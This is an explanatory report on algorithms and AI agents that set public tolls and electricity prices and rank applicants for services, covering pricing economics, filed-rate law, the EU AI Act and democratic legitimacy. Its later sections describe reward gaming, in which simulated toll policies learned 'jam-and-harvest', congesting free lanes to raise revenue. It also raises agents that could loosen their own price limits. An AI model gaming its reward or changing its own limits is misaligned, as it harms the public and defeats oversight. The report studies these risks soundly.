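# Artificial intelligence that sets public prices and allocates public services: constraints, fairness and oversight

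## What it means for a machine to set a public price

Public bodies charge for some of what they provide and ration the rest, and software now does much of the calculation. On three highways around Dallas and Fort Worth, private companies under contract to the Texas Department of Transportation run 43 miles of tolled express lanes under the name TEXpress Lanes. The lanes run beside free general-purpose lanes and are priced to keep traffic moving. They charge a dynamic toll, which changes about every five minutes in response to the traffic speed and volume that sensors measure along the road (TEXpress Lanes, 2026). Drivers pay the price shown on the sign when they enter, even if it changes afterwards.

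In much of the United States, power stations offer to sell electricity on a wholesale market, and every five minutes a program works out which of them should run and what price to set for a megawatt-hour at each point of the network.

Other software allocates things that are not for sale. In 2020, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a model that uses public records to estimate how likely a homeless person is to come to serious harm. The county ranks people for supportive housing by this estimate.

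In this report, "operator" means only the software that produces the price or the ranking, although engineers also use the word for the companies and people who run roads and grids. The responsible body is the agency, board or regulator that authorises the operator and answers for its decisions. The mandate is the legal and political instruction that sets out what the operator may decide and for what purpose. For decades operators followed rules that a person had written out in full. This report is about what changes when an operator learns its rule from experience, or acts as an agent that can plan and alter its own settings.

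### Why a public body charges or rations at all

The textbook case for a toll uses an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, in which two roads join the same two towns. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through it with numbers in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. The wide road always takes an hour, however many people use it. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and a full hour if all of them do.

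The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver who thinks only of their own journey takes it. Then x = 1 and the average journey time is 1, the same as it would be without the narrow road.

A planner who could assign each driver to a road would lower the average travel time. That average, in hours, is x · x + (1 − x) · 1, or x² − x + 1, which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75. Half the drivers would arrive in thirty minutes, and the other half would still take an hour.

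Without a planner, nobody has a reason to switch. A driver who joins the narrow road delays the others on it by a total of x, but considers only their own travel time, which is also x. A toll equal to x makes the driver pay for the delay to others. Travel time and toll on the narrow road now add up to 2x, so drivers spread out until 2x equals the 1 they would spend on the wide road, and traffic splits in half. Average travel time falls to 0.75 without anyone giving an order. The average without the toll was 4/3 of this optimum, and a 2002 theorem by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos, which Garrido-Merchán cites, shows that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any network where delay rises linearly with traffic.

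In this example, a driver on the narrow road now spends half an hour and pays a toll worth another half hour, for a total of 1. A driver on the wide road spends an hour, which is also 1, so nobody is better off than before the toll. The entire saving, an average of 0.25 per driver, is in the toll revenue, because half the drivers have paid 0.5 each. Whether the public gains depends on how the responsible body uses that revenue. The example also assumes that an hour is worth the same to everyone. When it is not, a toll sorts drivers by how much they are willing to pay, which reflects income as well as urgency.

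On real roads, unlike the narrow road, extra cars beyond a certain point reduce the number that get through. Geddes (2025), in *Markets for Transport*, quotes the US Federal Highway Administration's estimate that hourly throughput can fall by up to half once severe congestion sets in. He treats congestion as an ordinary shortage, with too little road at peak times and a price that cannot change. The price of a scarce thing, in this sense, is the level at which the amount people want matches the amount available. A lower price leads to queues, and a higher one leaves capacity unused. Even a crude price can reduce congestion considerably. Stockholm has charged drivers since 2006 to cross a ring around the city, about €2 at peak times and €1 otherwise, and Geddes reports a 20% fall in traffic and a 30–50% fall in queuing time.

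### How an electricity market clears

A toll system posts a price, measures how drivers respond and adjusts the price. An electricity market instead collects offers first and computes the price from them, because supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment.

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts for the next five minutes. A wind farm offers 40 megawatts at $0 per megawatt-hour, one gas plant offers 50 at $30, and an older gas plant offers 50 at $80. The program accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, taking all the wind, all of the first gas plant's offer and 10 megawatts from the older plant. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price, so every plant that runs receives $80 per megawatt-hour, including the wind farm. If demand were 85 megawatts, the older plant would stay off and the price would be $30, so the extra 15 megawatts of demand more than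 double the price everyone pays.

Actual clearing programs solve the same problem for hundreds of plants at once, within the limits of the transmission lines, and prices differ on either side of a congested line. In a shortage, with 145 megawatts of demand and 140 on offer, no offer is left to set the price, so someone must have decided beforehand what it should be. Markets then use a scarcity price, raised above production cost because supply is close to running out. It encourages every spare generator to run and large users to cut back, but it can also produce ruinous bills, as it did in Texas in February 2021, when the state regulator ordered the price up to its cap during a winter storm.

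In the United States, the bodies that run electricity markets are mostly independent of the companies that own the power stations. Geddes wants a similar independent body in each region to sell the right to use a given stretch of road at a given time, both in advance and on the spot. He acknowledges that nobody has yet priced a whole road network dynamically.

### How a priority score ranks a queue

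Public bodies refuse to sell some scarce services because the people who need them most are often the least able to pay. They then need another way to rank applicants, such as a priority score. The office computes this number for each applicant, sorts the list by score and makes offers from the top.

In the simplest version, the score is a sum of points. A housing office might give 10 points for each child, 20 for a disability and 1 for each month of waiting. A parent of two who has waited a year scores 32, and a disabled applicant without children who has waited six months scores 26. If one flat is free, the parent gets it. If the office raises the disability points from 20 to 30, the other applicant gets the flat, though neither person's circumstances have changed. The weights reflect a judgement about whose need counts for more, even though they look like bookkeeping.

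The other common version replaces points with a prediction, as in Allegheny County. This still involves a moral choice, which is now the decision about what to predict.

A score also doesn't reduce demand the way a price can. A higher toll shortens the queue because some drivers change their plans, but an applicant for housing still needs somewhere to live after their score goes down.

### Four degrees of autonomy

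Systems that set public prices vary widely in how much they decide on their own, and a press release that calls a system "AI" gives little indication of how much that is. These systems fall into four degrees of autonomy.

Under a **fixed schedule**, people write a table of prices in advance and the machine looks them up. In spring 2026, a driver with a transponder paid $1.50 for most of the day on one northbound stretch of Interstate 25 near Denver, and $4.15 between 4:30 and 6:00 in the afternoon. The *FY 2026-27 Toll Rate Adjustment Technical Memo* (Benton, 2026) lists seven express-lane corridors under Colorado's toll agency, four of which used fixed schedules. Stockholm's charge also follows a fixed schedule.

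**A hand-written formula with tunable settings** computes the price from live measurements, using a rule that people can read. Typically the rule raises the toll when speed, density or flow crosses a threshold and lowers it when traffic thins out. People keep control through the settings, such as the lowest and highest price allowed. Colorado's other three corridors use such a formula, and the agency's board approves the settings. The Texas lanes must by contract maintain a minimum speed of 50 miles an hour, and their standard toll has a soft cap of $1.15 a mile.

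With a **learned policy**, training produces the rule that turns observations into prices, instead of a person writing it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. For a toll, the observation might be the speeds and volumes on each stretch of road, the action the toll for the next five minutes, and the reward the number of vehicles carried, less a penalty whenever speed drops below the minimum. Because a toll set now affects the queue twenty minutes later, training aims to maximise the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. The system runs through thousands of simulated rush hours, and each time training makes the choices that preceded a high total more likely. The result is usually a neural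 network, whose numbers are harder to interpret than a threshold.

A related method keeps learning while it is in use. Stanford HAI's *Counting Cars* (2023) describes research led by Devansh Jalota in which tolls rise or fall in each period based only on the number of cars on each road. The method needs no data on where drivers are going or what their time is worth. The researchers found that it compared well with a hypothetical planner who had all of that information, and that it beat several traditional pricing methods in tests on real road networks. They did not report trying it on paying drivers. A public body that wanted to use it would face an unusual authorisation problem, because the pricing rule would keep changing after it was approved.

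**A language-model agent that can also alter the settings.** Such an agent receives a goal in words, reads reports, calls other programs and acts on what it finds. In a pricing system, it can leave the calculation of prices to another program and change the limits within which that program works. At the other three degrees, people change those limits.

In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*, Jadhav and More (2026) simulate a Budapest neighbourhood on a winter day, where households trade electricity with one another every hour. Every six hours, a language model reads a summary of how burdensome energy bills are for the community and sets a price ceiling, a price floor, a subsidy for poorer households and a carbon allowance. Its instructions are to reduce inequality without raising the net cost of grid power. The study measures inequality in the share of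 income that households spend on energy, with 0 meaning that all households spend the same share. Across five simulated populations, inequality averaged 0.351 with no intervention, 0.330 under a simple hand-written rule and 0.305 under the language model.

The model's lead over the hand-written rule was statistically robust on cost but not on inequality. The discount for poorer households also had no source of funds. Jadhav and More point out that the size of this subsidy accounts for nearly all the variation in inequality across their experiments. So they have shown that a language model can pick a sensible value for a subsidy, and they make no larger claim. They also insist on field trials before anyone uses such a system for real.

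### Which degrees are in use

Hand-written formulas are the standard way to set dynamic road tolls, and they are still replacing fixed schedules. In February 2025, Florida's transport department moved the 21-mile I-4 Express in Orlando to tolls that follow live traffic (Central Florida Public Media, *New dynamic toll pricing begins on I-4 Express*, 2025). In Colorado, Benton recommended converting another corridor from a schedule to a formula in July 2026.

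Learned pricing has been used on live traffic in at least one place. Ferrovial's *How machine learning is leveling-up Cintra’s real-time dynamic pricing* (2022) describes a second program that Cintra, its highways subsidiary, added to the formula on the three Texas roads. The program looks for unusual shifts in drivers' willingness to choose the express lanes and multiplies the toll up or down by a computed factor. It takes over at certain moments, and then the formula resumes control. The company argued that this hybrid keeps the pricing explainable, which is true of the formula but less obviously true of the factor. It is unclear whether the program still runs. TEXpress Lanes' description of Texas pricing mentions sensors and five-minute updates but no learned component, and Ferrovial's *Global Strategy and 2025 Performance* mentions only that rates can change every few minutes.

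On electricity grids, market clearing is an optimisation that people specified line by line, so it counts as a formula, though a very large one. Machine learning is used alongside it. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, most AI tools in the energy sector so far have produced forecasts of things like demand and prices. Where a clearing program takes expected demand as an input, a learned forecast changes the price even though no one has authorised prices set by machine learning.

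Grid control rooms also use language-model agents, but for other work. California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid, described in its *2025 Year in Review* a pilot that used language models to help coordinate planned maintenance. By mid-2026 the system was in production, and Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that each night it processes more than 500 requests for the next day's outages in under eight minutes. Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system, so readers should discount his enthusiasm, but the limits he describes are informative. Staff see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision, and the panel of grid practitioners he reports on advised against continuously retraining a model on the live grid.

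Research on grid agents is at an earlier stage than that deployment might suggest. *A-CPES* (2026), which proposes a framework for agents in energy systems, says that existing reinforcement learning and language models each do one designated job and that none of them "initiates, plans or closes a loop", though the paper is arguing for agents that would. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes its work as a first step towards agents that run simulation studies for transmission companies, under the human oversight that it takes the EU's AI Act to require.

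Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that a language model can write a power schedule that reads well but breaks the physical limits of the network. They use the model to plan and explain, have conventional solvers compute every number, and put a check between the solver and the person who reads the result. In their test on charging electric cars, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet as the same kind of model with a solver. In another test, on repairing simulated grid failures, the combined system fixed 17 of 39 cases. Jadhav and More divided the work similarly, using a conventional program to check every trade against the limits of the wires. Their simulation recorded no violations with the check and 55 without it.

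Less is known about public services. Points schemes are formulas. A model like Allegheny County's becomes a learned policy when the office ranks people by its output, although its developers fitted it to past records and never let it experiment with allocations. It is unclear how far agencies have gone towards letting language-model agents revise the allocation criteria.

### How this differs from a shop's pricing software

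Airlines, hotels and online shops have used automatic pricing for years. One reason to treat public systems differently is that people often cannot go elsewhere. An applicant for supportive housing cannot apply to a competing county instead, and a household cannot choose whose wires deliver its electricity. Express lanes are the mildest case because free lanes run beside them. TEXpress Lanes relies heavily on that fact to defend its tolls, but the defence weakens as the free lanes fill up.

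The law also sets the purpose of a public price. A shop may choose to charge whatever earns it the most, but Colorado's express lanes must meet a federal standard that requires traffic to move at 45 miles an hour or more for 90% of the time over a 180-day period. A toll that raised more money but missed the standard would be a failure. The Texas case shows that public and commercial purposes can overlap, because private companies there earn revenue from the same tolls that are supposed to keep traffic moving.

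A public body, unlike a shop, owes reasons for the prices it sets. Before toll rates change in Colorado, staff write a memo to their board explaining the change for each corridor. A learned policy can set a good price without giving staff any reasons to put in that memo.

These differences give "alignment" a fairly specific meaning here. In AI research, the word generally refers to getting a system to pursue what people intend rather than a measurable stand-in for it. For a public price, the intention that counts is the mandate, so an operator is aligned if it pursues all of the mandate, including the parts that nobody wrote into the reward.

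Suppose a toll system earns reward whenever express-lane traffic moves faster than 50 miles an hour. Very high tolls would achieve this by pushing most drivers out of the express lanes and into a jam on the free side. Nobody wanted that result, but nobody prohibited it in writing, because an engineer writing a formula by hand would not have thought of doing it. A system in training lacks that background knowledge and will end up charging those tolls if they score best. The unfunded subsidy in the Budapest simulation came from a similar gap. The agent's instructions covered inequality and the cost of grid power but included no budget, which a real ministry would have asked about first.

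When a mandate is too vague to settle a conflict between its aims, that is a reason to send the conflict back to the responsible body, which can answer for the choice. Colorado's toll policy, for example, asks staff to weigh speed, running costs, inflation, debt payments and future construction, and these considerations could conflict in some years. An operator that quietly settled such a conflict alone would be misaligned on this definition, even if it chose well.

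How people discover a pricing mistake depends on how autonomous the system is. Any driver can spot a mistake in a printed price schedule and complain about it. An engineer can find a mistake in a formula. A mistake in a learned policy may appear only in the prices it sets on days when conditions trigger it, so the main protection is a maximum price that people set outside the policy. A language-model agent with authority over the settings can change that maximum as well.

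## Who may authorise a machine to set public prices

A maximum price protects people only if the operator cannot change it. The law determines who can, and American electricity law is unusually strict about this. Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, companies that sell power wholesale or carry it between states may charge only rates that are "just and reasonable". Regulators treat this as a range in which rates are high enough for the company to cover its costs and attract investors, but low enough not to exploit customers who cannot go elsewhere.

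The company must also publish the rate before charging it. Judge Millett (2014), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), explained that utilities must publicly file their rates with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national energy regulator, and may charge no other rate. Lawyers call this the filed rate doctrine. A company normally gives 60 days' notice before changing its rate. FERC sometimes waives the notice period, and the D.C. Circuit (2007) heard a utility's challenge to one such waiver in New England.

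The doctrine binds the regulator too. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, quotes a Supreme Court summary under which the regulator cannot raise the price of gas already sold. The regulator also cannot make an exception for the sake of fairness. The tariff of the Southwest Power Pool, a grid in the central United States, allowed one year to bill users for upgrades that other companies had paid for, but eight years passed without a bill. FERC first waived the deadline and then concluded that it had no authority to do so. The D.C. Circuit (2021) agreed that FERC lacked this authority, although the users had arguably received a windfall.

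### How a formula can stand in for a number

A regulator can approve a formula instead of a specific price. As the D.C. Circuit (2023) described it, a utility with an approved formula doesn't file a new tariff every year. It reports its spending by category, and the formula is used to calculate the price from those figures.

Suppose a company that owns transmission lines has this formula:

price = (O + D + T + r · B) / L

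Here O is running costs, D is depreciation, T is taxes, B is the value of the lines, r is the return investors may earn on that value, and L is customers' peak demand in megawatts. If O is $40 million, D is $20 million, T is $10 million, B is $500 million and r is 8%, the company may collect $110 million. If L is 2,200 megawatts, customers pay $50,000 per megawatt for the year. If running costs rise to $51 million, the price rises to $55,000 without a new filing. If the company wants a 9% return, it has to make a new filing, because the approved formula fixes r.

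The formula also determines which costs a company can recover. The company bears any cost in a category the formula leaves out. Recovery also depends on timing. In a New England case that reached the D.C. Circuit (2022), FERC let two power companies recover the cost of meeting reliability standards only from the point when they had filed a rate and FERC had approved it.

Wholesale electricity markets take the idea further, since the regulator there approves the rules for an auction. In *Ways of Price Making and the Challenge of Market Governance*, Boyd (2020) argues that the struggle over prices has shifted to the technical design of the mechanism that produces them. Approving a mechanism does not guarantee good results. Boyd cites an estimate that bad market design and manipulation together cost California's economy as much as $45 billion in the western energy crisis of the early 2000s.

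Toll agencies work under different statutes and contracts, and FERC has no authority over them. The electricity cases are still a good test for a learned policy, because deciding them requires identifying exactly what a regulator has approved.

### Whether a learned policy can count as filed

A learned policy that stays fixed after approval is much like a formula. It can be written as price = f(x, θ), where x is the sensor readings and θ is the list of numbers inside the neural network. If θ never changes and the policy involves no randomness, the same readings always produce the same toll, and anyone who has θ and the sensor record can recompute every charge. Few people could predict the toll by looking at θ, just as few could predict the output of a program that clears a market with hundreds of power plants.

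A pricing policy that keeps learning is harder to fit into the rules for authorising prices. Suppose a simple policy sets a toll by multiplying traffic density by a coefficient, and raises the coefficient by 1% after each week in which the lanes miss their speed target. If the toll at a given density is $3.00 on the day of approval, then after a year of missed targets it is $3.00 × 1.01⁵², or about $5.03, a price the agency never published even though it published the learning rule.

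A defender could reply that the learning rule is itself a formula. If the agency files the starting numbers, the rule for updating them and the source of the data, every later price follows from what it filed, just as next year's transmission price follows from next year's costs. The doctrine does not invalidate a formula merely because it is long.

The comparison fails on notice. In the *Columbia Gas* litigation of the 1980s, the D.C. Circuit rejected a surcharge that FERC had allowed five pipelines to collect, because the buyers had no warning that the price might rise. A notice that "the toll may become whatever training makes it" gives drivers barely any warning. The inputs also differ, because an auditor can check a utility's running costs against invoices, whereas a learning toll draws on drivers' reactions to its own earlier prices, so the operator partly creates the data that will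 justify its next price. Finally, a regulator who finds a rate just and reasonable has looked at the prices a rule produces, which nobody can do for a network that doesn't exist yet.

A policy that keeps learning without review probably fails the test, though the question seems never to have come before a court. Successfully filing such a policy could also cause problems. If the network's output is the filed rate, then even an absurd toll is the lawful toll, and the rule against retroactive changes makes it hard to undo unless the statute or the tariff provides for refunds.

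### Freezing the model, approving the training, or approving the limits

A responsible body could approve one frozen version of the model and treat every retrained version as a new rate. Its staff can then run the approved version on past traffic to see what it would have charged. This approach delays updates. If each version requires 60 days' notice and the agency waits out each notice before filing again, it gets about six versions a year. A toll policy trained before a new bridge opens will misprice the road until the next version takes effect.

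The authorising body could instead approve the training procedure, meaning the data, the reward and the tests that each new version has to pass. European law already takes a similar approach to AI in general. Under *Recital 128*, as published by the European Commission, a system that continues to learn needs no fresh assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and that formed part of the original assessment. That works for changes that can be described beforehand, such as re-estimating a demand curve every month. It is less clear what determining a change in advance would mean when the change is supposed to depend on the data.

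The body could instead approve only the price band and the step limit, and let the operator set prices freely within them. Colorado's toll board and the Texas contracts already do a version of this with hand-written formulas. Electricity law also offers a precedent, since FERC lets some sellers charge market rates. In *Lockyer v. FERC* (2004), the federal appeals court for the western states accepted that practice on the condition that FERC first finds that the seller lacks market power and the seller keeps reporting its sales in enough detail for FERC to check.

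Ordinary board members can understand price limits, but a wide band does little to constrain the price. A board that approves a range of $1 to $15 has approved $15 for every hour of the year and must be ready to defend that price. The operator can also pursue revenue at the expense of speed while staying within the band.

The most defensible arrangement is to have a frozen model set prices within limits that only the responsible body can change. A retrained model counts as a new version and has to go through notice and tests. This is slower than engineers would like. It also does not allow a language-model agent to adjust its own price band, because the band is legally the rate.

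### How far an agency can hand its powers to software

Legislatures give pricing powers to particular bodies, which cannot always delegate them. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A fixed price schedule would easily meet the second condition, but a learned policy that trades speed against revenue looks much more like discretion.

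In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive most of his interest charges. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive them, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. An agency that lets software set prices without a clear statutory basis risks a similar ruling.

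American scholars have been more relaxed. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning fits comfortably within the constitutional limits on delegation. Congress has to give an agency an intelligible principle to follow, and people have to tell a learning algorithm in mathematical terms what to maximise, so on their account the algorithm is closer to a measuring instrument than to an official. This argument is persuasive for a learned policy with a fixed reward, but much less so for an agent that receives its goal in words and decides what they require. Courts may tolerate drastic pricing in an emergency, as the Texas Supreme Court did in 2024 over the winter-storm prices, but in that case human commissioners had ordered the prices.

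### What the EU AI Act covers and what it leaves out

The European Union regulates the software more directly. Its AI Act attaches most of its duties to systems it classes as high-risk, and its *Annex III* lists the uses that qualify. Of the two most relevant entries, one covers AI meant as a safety component in running road traffic or in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. The other covers AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

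High-risk status imposes duties on a system's supplier and user but does not prohibit the system. The supplier must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use training data of adequate quality, document how the system works, build in automatic logs, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and many public bodies must also complete impact assessments and registration.

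How the rules treat pricing depends almost entirely on the term "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, narrowed that term. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

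The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify AI that watches traffic and adjusts the traffic lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing how the road runs. A tool that forecasts demand on the grid is not high-risk either, nor is one that forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes and directly influences market players. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the second tool could affect the stability of the grid, but does not consider the link to harm direct enough. The high-risk rules apply to infrastructure on the further condition that a member state has identified the organisation using the system as a critical entity.

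It follows that these pricing systems fall outside the high-risk categories:

- fixed schedules and hand-written formulas, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote;
- a learned dynamic toll or congestion charge that does nothing except set the price;
- a learned forecast that feeds an electricity market, and a learned electricity tariff or scarcity price, so long as a failure would not endanger anyone.

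Annex III mentions pricing only for life and health insurance, but other pricing systems would also be high-risk if they had a safety function. A toll system that also controlled signals or closed lanes would probably have one. So might a price signal that thousands of home batteries responded to at once, if an error could bring down part of the grid. That argument is easier to make under the July amendment, which tests what happens on failure, than under the Commission's May draft. The draft also counts help with access to water and energy as an essential benefit, so AI that decides who gets such help with an electricity bill is high-risk even when the AI that sets the tariff is not. It is less certain whether a toll discount for poorer drivers counts as an essential benefit.

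The high-risk category is much broader for public services. The Commission's examples include ranking applicants for social housing by urgency and dividing scarce hours of home care among people who need it. A model like Allegheny County's would almost certainly be high-risk in Europe, even if a caseworker made the final decision, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. A supplier could not avoid the classification by splitting the work among several agents, because the Commission assesses linked agents as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

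Recital 58 of the EU AI Act gives the reason for this attention, which is that people who apply for essential help usually depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority. A household that cannot choose its electricity network is in a similar position. The Act's high-risk list leaves out tolls, which is reasonable where drivers can use a free lane alongside. It also leaves out household energy tariffs, which is harder to defend, at least for people who would go cold at a higher price.

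The duties have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the date for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission's guidelines are not law. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

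### The United Arab Emirates' plan

While Europe was postponing its rules, the United Arab Emirates' prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced in April 2026 that 50% of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes agents that would support decisions, evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time. A taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, runs the project in phases, with continuous assessment. The government will judge ministers and directors partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI.

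The Dubai Media Office reported that in May the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, along with a plan to train 80,000 federal employees. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026) describes an August meeting of more than 100 officials that began the next phase under the principle "human leads, AI enables", a more cautious phrase than April's.

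The April announcement does not define what would count towards the 50%, so an agent that books appointments could count as much as one that refuses a benefit. It gives no rule on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes or how a person can appeal, and it does not mention prices. Rewarding ministers for speed also gives them a reason to approve an agent before working out its limits. Computer Weekly called the plan a structural redesign of government and a step towards what could become autonomous government. That is a fair description of the ambition, but so far there is more evidence of planning than of agents making decisions.

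A few weeks before the plan appeared, Santoro (2026) made a broader criticism in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, which is mainly about American cities. He argues that a human reviewer at the end of the process does not keep a government accountable, because by then other people have already fixed the objectives and the trade-offs. He imagines a city platform that sets its own intermediate goals. Electricity prices start to vary, investment drifts towards districts that already do well, and no single decision is clearly wrong. He proposes settling in advance what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must pause, and writing all this into the purchase contract. The city is imaginary, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens. But his point about timing applies directly to the Emirates, where agents are supposed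 to improve services as they go.

### Whether lawful is enough

A toll can be legal and still feel to the people who pay it like something a machine imposed on them. Philosophers disagree about whether that feeling reflects anything important.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that a public decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in making it and understand how it was made, and that reliance on algorithms steadily reduces both. He models the argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which holds that knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Danaher considers two responses but ends up rather pessimistic, because keeping algorithms out of government would sacrifice real benefits and he doubts that helping people keep up with them will work.

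For a toll, Danaher would presumably want the public to help choose the reward and the price band, and would want a rule simple enough to argue about, even if a more complicated one moved more cars. His argument cannot mean that drivers should vote every five minutes, since they never took part in setting individual prices under hand-written formulas either. But under those formulas they could go to a board meeting and object that the toll started to rise at too low a density, whereas a learned policy may have no such threshold to object to.

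Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the community as a whole, as well as to the people a decision disadvantages. An agency that used a machine to set road tolls would need to publish who authorised the system, what it maximises, what it has charged, and evidence that it serves its official purpose rather than, say, raising revenue. A driver would not need to know why the toll was $7.35 and not $7.10. An opaque network could meet this standard if the agency explained that much about it, and even a readable formula could fail if the agency kept it secret.

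The reply to both is that results matter most. Richard Arneson has long argued that political procedures, including democracy, get their legitimacy from their outcomes. A more moderate version for public pricing would let an elected or accountable body choose the goal, set the limits and keep the power to switch the operator off, and then judge the operator by the results on the road. This approach requires a test such as Colorado's federal standard of 45 miles an hour for 90% of the time. It would also require independent measurement and a board willing to act on it, but nobody would have to explain the network's reasoning.

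How much explanation a machine's decisions need depends largely on whether people can check the outcome without examining the process. Anyone with a sensor can measure traffic speed, so good results are a fairly strong justification for an express-lane toll, provided someone also measures traffic in the free lanes and who ends up in them. No instrument can show that a housing list put the right family first, so the justification has to rest more on the process. This is a reason to require more explanation for a priority score than for a toll, and the EU makes roughly that distinction.

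### When people accept algorithmic decisions

Experiments give some support to each side. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to assess decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, or by the two together. Respondents saw politicians alone as the most open to citizens' participation. They rated politicians working with AI no worse than politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results. They tended to regard decision-making by AI alone as illegitimate.

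Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) varied more of the details. They gave people short descriptions of public decisions that differed in importance, data, errors and human involvement. How legitimate people found an automated decision depended partly on its importance. Human oversight raised acceptance, most of all for weighty matters such as parole and healthcare, and it did so even when the system was likely to make significant errors. That last result is uncomfortable in light of Santoro's argument, because it suggests that an agency could gain acceptance by adding a reviewer who changes very little. People also punished human decision-makers more than algorithms for the same mistakes.

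Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud, and the results partly support Lazar's emphasis on explanation. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, but the effects did not hold equally well in both cases.

None of these people had to pay a toll or lose a flat, and opinions about road pricing can change a good deal with experience. In Stockholm, roughly a third of residents supported the congestion charge before the 2006 trial. In the referendum that September, after several months of paying the charge and driving on emptier roads, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it.

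## What the operator is told to maximise

Telling the operator of a toll road to maximise revenue, the most obvious goal, can make traffic much worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Pricing of Express Lanes*, Pandey, Wang and Boyles (2019) trained toll policies on simulated Texas highways. The policies that earned the most first priced drivers out of the express lanes until the free lanes jammed. They then charged high tolls to drivers escaping the jam. Researchers had already seen this pattern in simpler simulations and named it "jam-and-harvest".

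An operator can raise more revenue by setting a toll high enough to make the free lanes more congested. In a hypothetical example, drivers value their time at $20 an hour, the express lanes save three minutes, and 1,000 drivers an hour can use them. A $1 toll fills the lanes and raises $2,000 over two hours. If the toll is $4 throughout, nobody pays it in the first hour to save three minutes. Those 1,000 cars join the free lanes and slow them down, so by the second hour the express lanes save twelve minutes. That saving is worth $4, so 1,000 drivers pay the toll and the operator collects $4,000 over the two hours.

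### Inside the toll simulation

Pandey and colleagues simulated four road networks. One copied 2.9 miles of the LBJ TEXpress lanes in Dallas. Another copied the 11-mile MoPac express lanes in Austin, with 49,273 vehicles in a three-hour evening peak. The other two were simple test layouts.

On the Dallas and Austin roads, the program receives a count of the vehicles on each stretch every five minutes, with random error added to imitate real sensors. It has no information about where drivers are going or how much they value their time. A neural network turns the counts into a toll between $0.10 and $4.00 at each tolling point. Simulated drivers compare the toll with the current travel times and pick a lane, and standard traffic-flow equations determine how the cars move. The program then receives its reward and the next counts.

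In the revenue version, the reward for each five minutes is the toll multiplied by the number of vehicles that pay it, summed over all the tolling points. In the travel-time version, the reward is the negative of the number of vehicles on the road multiplied by the time they spend there. Over the whole peak, the rewards add up to total revenue in the first version and the negative of total travel time in the second.

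Training varies the tolls slightly at random, adjusts the network after every ten simulated rush hours, and repeats this up to 200 times, for a maximum of 2,000 rush hours. The Dallas network took less than half an hour to train, and the Austin network took about 23 hours.

The program learned to maximise revenue more easily than to reduce travel time. The toll appears directly in the revenue reward, so the program gets immediate feedback on each price. A toll affects travel time only through the traffic that follows, and by the end of the peak it is hard to work out which of many tolls caused a queue. An engineer who is short of time will therefore get a working revenue policy first, but ease of learning is a poor reason to choose revenue as the goal.

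### What the revenue policies did to traffic

The two goals produced very different traffic conditions. Pandey and colleagues measured the jamming by subtracting the number of vehicles in the express lanes from the number in the free lanes at each moment and taking the highest value during the peak period.

| Road and goal | Revenue | Total travel time | Largest excess of vehicles in the free lanes |
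|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, most revenue | $4,718 | 1,396 hours | 987 |
| Dallas, least travel time | $254 | 642 hours | 541 |
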